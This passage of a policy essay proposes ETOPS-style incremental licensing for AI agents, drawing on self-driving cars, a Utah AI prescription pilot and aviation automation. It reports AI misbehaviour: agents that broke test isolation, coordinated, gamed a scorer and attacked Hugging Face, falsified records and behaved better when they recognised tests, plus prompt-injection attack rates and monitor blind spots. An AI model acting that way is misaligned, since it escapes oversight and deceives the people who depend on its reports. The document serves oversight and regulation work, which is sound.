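The company must therefore also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what it should cover, which for driverless testing includes the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, how remote staff will help when it gets stuck, and the average and longest delays in their connection to it. DMV staff review the safety case and may consult outside experts. Testing permits last two years. A company that wants to change certain operating conditions of a driverless test must apply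 again with a safety case.

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, or limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles drive. In 2023 it took both kinds of action against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, and neither depended on a crash rate. That August, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. In October another Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information.

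Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the most extensive published safety record. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. There were few serious crashes, so the 85% figure is imprecise. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but the paper was peer-reviewed and the company has published much of the data.

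The study covers more than 1,000 times the mileage California requires at either testing stage for cars, but only about a fifth of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to compare deaths. Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, once it had permission.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot program in which an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements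 and the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's letter of 21 April, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after it goes out. In Phase Three, physicians check only a random sample. Sampling can show how often common errors occur, but it misses most individual errors.

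Reports differ on how many cases each phase covers. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, says Phase One covers the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, both citing Politico, describe physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Reviewing 250 prescriptions per class would take many more reviews but would be better at catching a fault that affects only one class.

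The state's letter requires the system to show "consistent safety" before it moves to Phase Two, but gives no acceptable rate of disagreement or harm. A count of cases couldn't settle what rate is acceptable. By the rule of three, even if 1,250 patients had no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk from its system's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

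Utah later published five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the system did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720 requests) | 655 | 65, because the physician wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a physician (280 requests) | 193 | 87, because the system was too cautious |

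The 65 cases matter most for Phase Two, when those renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. They aren't necessarily errors, since a patient whose physician wanted another blood test might have been fine without it. Still, 91% agreement is less reassuring than the 99.2% agreement with physicians' treatment plans that Doctronic reported to Utah's regulators, based on 500 urgent care cases. The company had reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task.

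The pilot does not seem to have left Phase One, despite early headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without physicians. Physicians still had to approve every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) agreed to a 12-month pilot, which may end before the system qualifies for the second phase.

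Doctronic sends the state monthly reports, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Physician review addresses the worry about immediate harm, but not the board's objection to how the state approved the later phases. TechTarget also reports a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, that a vendor could change its system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

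Utah announced three more medical pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI's system will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness's will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health's will prescribe acne treatments, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it can start a treatment. At first, two doctors will check each of its prescriptions. All three companies need the state's written consent before moving to a later phase, according to the French report *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. They could make the state less dependent on what the companies tell it.

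### Automation in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about removing human supervision. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies each automated task separately, because one airplane may need close supervision for one task and none for another:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task instead? |
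|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

The category helps determine how reliable the system must be and what training the pilot needs. Autonomous systems face the hardest test because nobody can step in if the system meets conditions its designers didn't expect.

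The framework does not let a task move up a category on the basis of the automation's good service record. The FAA intends the framework as a first step toward more specific requirements. The FAA also warns that pilots who routinely use automation may rely on it too much and lose the skill to do the task themselves. A good record could therefore make the human backup less reliable, even as it makes people more willing to depend on the automation.

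European regulators have considered reducing human supervision by letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, there was no adequate way to show that these flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might fall ill or fall asleep, and a colleague who had just woken up might not be alert enough to take over in an emergency. Nobody else would be at the controls to catch the lone pilot's mistakes.

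Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and ALPA, had campaigned against single-pilot cruise. They argue that a second pilot at the controls is an essential safeguard and that airlines and manufacturers want to remove it to save money. The unions have jobs to protect, but the study supports their main safety argument. It found that supporters couldn't show single-pilot cruise was safe enough, though it didn't find that the practice was dangerous. Under EASA's approach, supporters have to show it is safe enough before airlines can try it with passengers.

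### How developers and users loosen control of agents

Developers often release an agent to a small group first. In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a version of its Claude model that could click and type in their web browsers. Instructions hidden in a web page or email could take control of the agent. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defenses and 11.2% with them. The company kept the agent away from some kinds of sites, such as financial services, and asked users to approve high-risk actions. By the end of the year it had opened the agent to all paying subscribers. Anthropic chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to widen access, without needing approval from anyone outside the company.

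Users also loosen control as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of people using its programming agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for signs of trouble.

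That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where people can undo many mistakes. But even 750 sessions without a disaster would be consistent with a disaster rate of about one in 250 sessions. Users who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

Nor does greater autonomy have to follow from greater ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult its user before every action. A simple agent can have a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations all day without supervision. Feng and his co-authors define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

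| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may not be able to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

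The difference between neighboring levels can be small in practice. A Level 4 agent that needs only one click of approval to do something harmful may be nearly as dangerous as a Level 5 agent, especially if its user has stopped reading the requests.

### Certificates that limit autonomy

Feng and his co-authors propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. Each certificate would cover one combination of AI model, instructions and tools in one kind of environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, as long as it wasn't the developer.

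The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent will never operate above the level requested. The issuer would test the agent privately and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, though a minor change could get a faster review. The renewal rule would address Mello's worry about systems that change after approval.

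Developers could use a certificate as part of a safety case. For example, they could argue that an agent is safe for a particular job because it will always consult an expert first. The certificate alone would not show that the agent was safe, because an agent that reliably asked for approval could still make a terrible suggestion, and its user could approve it.

Feng and his co-authors suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first give the agent a set of tasks with no human help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise, they repeat the test with more and more help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level.

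An agent can fail the first test because it is designed to wait for permission or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. Both kinds of agent would get a lower level, but only the first has a real limit on its autonomy. The second might reach Level 5 after an upgrade to its AI model. The issuer would need to find out why an agent needed help, so the autonomy case would have to describe the controls that stop it from acting alone. The proposal includes no trial of either the certificates or the evaluation.

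### Promotion for each skill

Certificates set a limit but don't specify what record would justify raising it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for deciding this. An agent would have a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so it might send routine appointment reminders by itself while a person still approved its replies to complaints.

For each skill, the agent at first only observes people at work. Once a person authorizes it, the agent produces drafts in a *sandbox*, isolated from the outside world, and a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level, its work can affect the outside world once a person approves it. At the highest level, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

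After the observation stage, promotion depends on the *correction rate*, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. Weber and Taneja divide the outputs into equal batches and require all of the following:

1. The correction rate in the latest batch is lower than it was three batches earlier.
2. It is also at or below a fixed maximum.
3. If there is a validated automatic scoring system, enough of the outputs pass it.
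4. A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records that decision.

Suppose each batch contains 50 outputs, the maximum correction rate is 5%, and people correct 10, 6, 4 and then 2 outputs in successive batches. The rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so the agent meets the first two conditions. But with a batch this small, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The person who authorizes the promotion needs to know that range. They also need to know whether the last two corrections fixed spelling mistakes or dangerous advice, because the correction rate counts both equally.

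The first condition would also block promotion for an agent that never needed a correction, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. A better rule would accept either a falling rate or one that stayed very low.

Demotion needs no human decision. The system lowers the agent's level for a skill if the correction rate rises above a set limit, or if its inputs become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorization. This makes it easier to lose autonomy than to gain it, which is sensible when continuing to trust a faulty agent would be worse than supervising a good one for a while.

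The automatic demotion depends on somebody noticing mistakes. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully. They recommend *seeded checks*, in which someone adds known errors to the work to see whether reviewers catch them. The problem may be worst at the highest level, where people look only at exceptions. An error that nobody reviews doesn't raise the correction rate, so the demotion rule could become less sensitive when the agent has the most freedom.

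Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a small trial of the software meant to support this system. Each part of the trial used 40 to 60 prompts, and a second AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the agent could only look up an expert's materials, and 0.957 after the software organized them into guidance on the expert's methods and style. On prompts about a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The trial did not promote or demote an agent, so it did not test whether the rules would give autonomy to the right agents or take it away in time.

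## Would the ETOPS approach work for AI agents?

Regulators have granted and cut ETOPS permissions for four decades, but nobody seems to have explicitly proposed ETOPS as a model for licensing AI agents. DeSantis came closest in 2013 with his argument about new technology such as the 787's batteries. The comparison below is therefore untested, and the numbers in its licensing scheme are only illustrative.

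| Element | In ETOPS | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failure metric | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Serious unauthorized actions per 1,000 agent-hours |
| Hours of exposure | Engine-hours across the world fleet | Hours that all copies of the same agent spend on the same kind of task |
| Diversion limit | Longest flying time to an adequate airport on one engine | Longest time an agent may run before a person reviews its work |
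| Fixed configuration | The CMP document | A named model version with set instructions, tools, memory and monitoring |
| Operator approval | Permission for one airline | Permission for one company to run the agent |
| Fleet-wide reporting | Reports to the regulator within 96 hours | Reports from every company that runs the agent to a body outside the developer |
| Withdrawal | A shorter limit or an airworthiness directive | A shorter running time, or the loss of a tool, for every copy |

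Engine shutdowns are useful to count because they are common enough to measure and usually do no harm. A metric for agents needs the same two properties, so it should include attempted actions that a monitor blocks, just as the FAA counts engines shut down as a precaution.

The diversion limit is harder to apply to AI agents. An airplane flies away from a safe airport at a known speed, but an agent can email a confidential file to a stranger in its first second of work. Limiting an agent's running time helps only if someone can still undo whatever it does in that time.

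Keeping an agent's configuration fixed is also harder than it looks. The system that Weber and Taneja describe stores people's corrections and uses them to steer later answers within hours, while the underlying model stays the same. Two companies could start with identical agents and have different ones a week later. A CMP document for agents would have to cover the stored corrections as well as the model.

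### A scheme for agents that fix software bugs

Suppose a regulator licenses agents to fix bugs in companies' software. Each agent works on a copy of the code and can run tests, but a person must approve its changes before customers receive them. A serious unauthorized action is any attempt to use a password, system or data that the task doesn't cover, or to send something outside the company. A badly written fix doesn't count, because the reviewer is supposed to catch it. Harm that an agent causes within its permissions, such as deleting the wrong test data, doesn't count either. Companies would therefore have to report that harm separately, as airlines report engines that keep running but don't respond properly.

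At first a person approves every action. The regulator then allows longer unsupervised runs if the chance of a serious unauthorized action during one run is at most 1 in 20,000. That chance is about *r* × *t*, where *r* is the rate of such actions per agent-hour and *t* is the length of the run in hours. The third column applies the rule of three at 95% confidence.

| Longest unsupervised run | Highest permitted rate per 1,000 agent-hours | Agent-hours needed without a failure | Time needed with 100 agents | Time needed with 30,000 agents |
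|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05 | 60,000 | 25 days | 2 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.01 | 300,000 | 4 months | 10 hours |
| 50 hours | 0.001 | 3 million | 3½ years | 4 days |

An agent has no equivalent of a second engine, so the formula does not square its failure rate. Halving that rate therefore only doubles the agent's permitted run, whereas it would quadruple a twin's.

A monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out can serve as the second engine. Suppose an agent attempts a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two fail independently, an attempt gets through once in a million hours. If the monitor is a copy of the same model and misses half of these attempts because it makes the same misjudgments, one gets through every 20,000 hours, 50 times as often.

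Each company would have to earn its own approval by showing that its staff can stop every agent quickly, restore the code from a backup and keep records that the agents can't change. It would have 96 hours to report any serious action by an agent. If the cause could affect other copies of the agent, the regulator would cut the limit for all of them at once.

### What the published figures allow

Anthropic has released enough information to try the metric. At any given moment in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. A monitor screened every action before the agent took it. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

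If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they logged about 22 million agent-hours in August. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about 1 per 1,000 agent-hours, which is 20 times the highest rate in the table. Mint reported that a second system reviewed records of the agents' work afterwards, and that about 50 of its highest-priority cases a week went to people. Those cases amount to about 0.01 per 1,000 agent-hours, which is low enough for five-hour runs.

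The two rates differ by a factor of about 100, and neither is right, because some blocked decisions were probably false alarms, some of the 50 cases may have been harmless, and both systems can miss things. The two systems may also cover different agents. A regulator would need to define a serious action as carefully as the FAA defined a shutdown, and someone other than the developer would need to check how the developer applied it.

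The number of agents matters too. At a rate of 0.01 serious unauthorized actions attempted per 1,000 agent-hours, 30,000 agents running continuously would attempt about seven a day. That might be tolerable if nearly all of them were easy to stop and undo. For a task in which a single such action could be disastrous, the regulator would also have to limit the number of agents.

The hour is an awkward unit for measuring an agent's safety. Anthropic's figures imply about 45 decisions per agent-hour. If a new model worked twice as fast and was equally safe in each decision, its hourly failure rate would double. Companies should therefore report the number of decisions as well as hours.

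### Why ten hours can't replace two years

Anthropic's 30,000 agents would log 300,000 agent-hours in ten hours. The Pratt & Whitney engines on the first 767s took nearly two years to log about that many engine-hours. In that time they ran through winters, went through overhauls and were serviced by many different mechanics. The agents' ten hours would cover one working day at one company, probably with one version of the monitor and only a few models.

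Copies of a model are more alike than engines of one type, because the copies are the same file, while engines built from the same drawings still differ in their small flaws and wear. Copies may act differently because they have different tasks and because word selection is usually somewhat random, but they share any mistaken tendency from training. Running a thousand copies on one task shows how the model's behavior varies on that task, but very little about what it would do on another.

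Suppose the danger comes from conditions that all the agents share on a given day, such as a faulty update to their tools. The number of independent trials is then the number of days. A hundred days without trouble would give the 30,000 agents 72 million clean agent-hours. If every hour were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.00004 per 1,000 agent-hours. But if only the days are independent, the chance of a bad day could still be as high as 3%, or about one a month. If 700 agents misbehaved on each bad day, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.03 per 1,000 agent-hours, 700 times the first limit.

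A regulator should therefore require variety as well as hours. For the bug-fixing agents, it might ask for results from at least 20 companies over at least 60 days, with no company supplying more than a tenth of them.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

An incident in July 2026 showed how strongly agents' failures can be linked. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could hack software. It had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

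METR studied only the agents that had joined the shared message board, so 700 out of 1,200 isn't the failure rate for all of OpenAI's agents. If there were 30,000 agents in total, for example, 700 would be about 2%. But independent failures would almost never result in 700 agents attacking the same target within a few days.

The incident began with a common cause and then cascaded from agent to agent. Many agents had impossible tasks because the test's designers had unknowingly included software flaws that nobody could exploit as instructed. These agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents then recruited and directed one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back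 to it.

Using several different models did not prevent this. The agents had the same kind of test, the same flawed tasks and a way to send messages. However, one agent called the activity malicious and took no part, according to the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

Whether the agents kept their license would depend on whether the regulator counted the attack as one event or 700. Suppose the agents had run for 300,000 hours in total. One event would give a rate of 0.003 per 1,000 agent-hours, low enough for five-hour runs. Counting 700 events would give a rate of 2.3, which is 46 times the limit for even a one-hour run. If two engines stopped on one flight, the FAA would count two shutdowns, but it would act without waiting for the average. An AI regulator should likewise treat any failure that spreads between agents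 as grounds for an immediate restriction.

A limit on running time might have helped. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages, and the attack on Hugging Face began nearly three days later. A person reviewing the agents' work on the first evening would have had plenty to find. But limiting each agent separately would not have been enough, because new groups of agents joined on 10 and 11 July and could use what the earlier ones had left behind. The limit has to apply to the whole group and to anything its members share.

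METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, so a regulator would need records that agents cannot alter.

### Models change faster than a probation year

Developers often replace an AI model within months. A model that lasts six months can't complete a year's probation, as an airline would at 120 minutes, and a 12-month average will combine the results of at least two models. The pace is also increasing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

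Aviation engineers have noticed a similar problem with AI-written software. Aerospace America's *Scaling autonomy* warns, "We can now generate software faster than we can believe it." It describes three periods in which engineers need justified confidence in a system: while they develop it, while it decides and acts, and while they learn from its operation. A service record covers only the last period, and a short-lived model's record may come too late to be useful.

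Giving an agent more autonomy also changes its work. An engine does much the same job over the mid-Atlantic as it does near Ireland, at least until the other one fails. But if an agent may run for five hours instead of one, people will give it longer jobs, and it will meet more obstacles before anyone checks its work. If it also gets a new tool, it can make mistakes that were impossible before. Its record from one-hour runs is then a poor guide to how it will perform, just as the Trent 1000's record in ordinary cruise was a poor guide to what would happen after hours at high thrust.

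### Agents that can recognize a test

Testing before release could make up for a short service record, but only if agents behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that they had trained models to take fewer covert actions. However, the trained models also showed more signs of recognizing that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they recognized it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

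If an agent recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those, its measured failure rate will be a tenth of its real one. Longer testing won't correct this, because the error comes from the test conditions and not from too few hours. Conditions on an engine test stand also differ from those in flight, but an engine can't recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

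The bias can also go the other way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and were trying to cheat the scorer. An agent with no scorer to satisfy might not have attacked. Test results could therefore overstate some dangers and understate others.

A regulator will need both tests and a service record. Test results can mislead if an agent recognizes that it is being tested, and a model used for only a few months has little time to build a service record. The regulator should compare the two. If an agent fails in ordinary use several times as often as its tests predicted, the regulator should stop accepting those tests as grounds for longer limits.

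### A time horizon is more like an airplane's range

METR also publishes a measure called the *time horizon*. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours can do about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. Because the horizon is given in minutes or hours, it could easily be mistaken for the length of time a model can safely run.

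The agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. It also doesn't measure harm. An agent that reads private files on the way to a correct answer counts as succeeding, while one that stops because it lacks permission counts as failing. And a 50% success rate is far below the reliability that a license would require.

The time horizon is closer to an airplane's range. The first 777 had the range to cross an ocean, but its range didn't measure how often its engines would stop. Longer range made ETOPS approval more valuable to airlines, and it also meant a crew could get into trouble farther from an airport. Similarly, when an agent's time horizon grows, a regulator can expect that people will want to give it more freedom and that it could do more damage with that freedom. A large increase in the time horizon would be a good reason to repeat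 the safety tests.

### What could make the scheme work

The first remedy for most of these problems is a narrow license. The FAA never gave twins a general approval to fly, and its longest limits apply only in certain regions. Licensing an agent only to fix bugs in one programming language, with a fixed set of tools, would make its past hours of work more like its future ones. It would also keep the job from expanding unnoticed as the limit rises. The drawback is that much of an agent's commercial value lies in doing many different jobs.

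Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's *autonomy* (how far it operates without its user) from its *agency* (its capacity to carry out an intention, which depends partly on its tools). A regulator can limit each separately. For example, it might let an agent that can only read code run for a day, but check hourly on one that can also install software.

The same separation helps with actions that nobody can undo. An agent can edit a copy of some code for hours at little risk, because people can throw the copy away, but it can't take back a payment, a published password or an attack on another company. If the software holds such actions until a person approves them, the agent always has a safe place to stop, like an airliner with an airport nearby. This works only if those actions are rare enough for people to consider each one properly.

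Changes to the agent would need a new approval, but the process could be quick. When a developer replaces the model, the new version could start with one-hour runs and repeat a standard set of tasks alongside the old one. If it did no worse over several weeks at several companies, it could move up to five hours. Boeing, similarly, didn't have to repeat the whole 777 program for each later version of the plane. But the shortcut is riskier for AI, because a new model may have little in common with its predecessor.

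Reporting is the weakest element today. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Employees can flag incidents, and the company aims to publish the simplest within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which are probably the most serious, have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI decides what to disclose.

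OpenAI has also warned that its reports don't show how often misalignment happens. They describe failures but not how many hours the agents ran, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Earlier that month, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, but an airline must report an engine shutdown to the FAA even if it resembles an earlier one.

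Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI were also slow, reporting similar incidents months afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard for such disclosures and hopes its framework will be a first step toward one.

Independent investigators could do for agents what FAA engineers did for engines under the "fix all problems" approach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training caused the behavior, and whether the developer's fix would address that cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A regulator would therefore have to shorten the limit before the investigation finished and restore it later.

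METR's own work on the Hugging Face attack shows both the value of outside access and its limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions without saying so. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and said this had affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. One reader of the LessWrong copy called for the same access that the NTSB has after an air crash, if necessary by law, which could reduce that worry because investigators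 would no longer need an invitation.

### Who could grant and withdraw permission

No American agency now oversees AI agents in general the way the FAA oversees airliners. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reported. Agencies can still act within their own fields. The FAA can decide whether an airline may use AI in a cockpit, California's DMV can license a driverless car, and Utah can set conditions for an AI system that renews prescriptions. None of them can approve or suspend a model everywhere it is used.

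Existing regulators could handle half of the ETOPS approach. They could give operational approval to the hospitals, banks or airlines they already supervise, but somebody else would have to provide type design approval for the agent. Even operational approval would take preparation. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, used the FAA as a case study and found that the agency would need to update its methods for software, testing, training and cybersecurity. It also found that a shortage of expert staff and a lack of standards for testing AI could affect the whole federal government.

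The European Union comes closer, because its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine one that refuses. This power resembles an airworthiness directive, but the EU has no matching system for granting more autonomy in steps. It is also less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

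A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These reports could supply part of the fleet-wide record, but the law doesn't let the state shorten an agent's running time.

Even without a new law, a private certifier could offer something like type approval, and customers or insurers could insist on it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check how the company counts failures and hours. But they would have no legal power to withdraw permission, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. The FAA, by contrast, can cut a diversion limit even when the manufacturer and every airline object.

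### Where testing has to come first

When an agent fixes bugs, a regulator can start with short runs and learn from mistakes. Some tasks don't allow this, because the first serious failure could be a disaster or there is no useful short version. Examples include controlling part of a power grid and testing live computer networks for weaknesses. For these tasks, the developer would need to make a safety case before the agent began work, as Boeing did for the 777.

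The "lessons learned" part could begin with Hugging Face. Testers should give agents some impossible tasks and broken tools, and see whether they report the problem or look for a way around it. They should run thousands of copies together, because testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the message board. The runs should last at least as long as the license would allow. Testers must also use the same configuration that customers receive, and every serious action needs a proven remedy before approval.

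The equivalent of Boeing's eight test diversions is a drill in which, with the main monitor switched off, staff have to stop every copy of the agent, cut off its access and restore the affected systems. Staff from the company that will run the agent should take part, as United's did. The drill measures what people and their other safeguards can do after the agent has failed, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent recognizes a test in its ordinary work.
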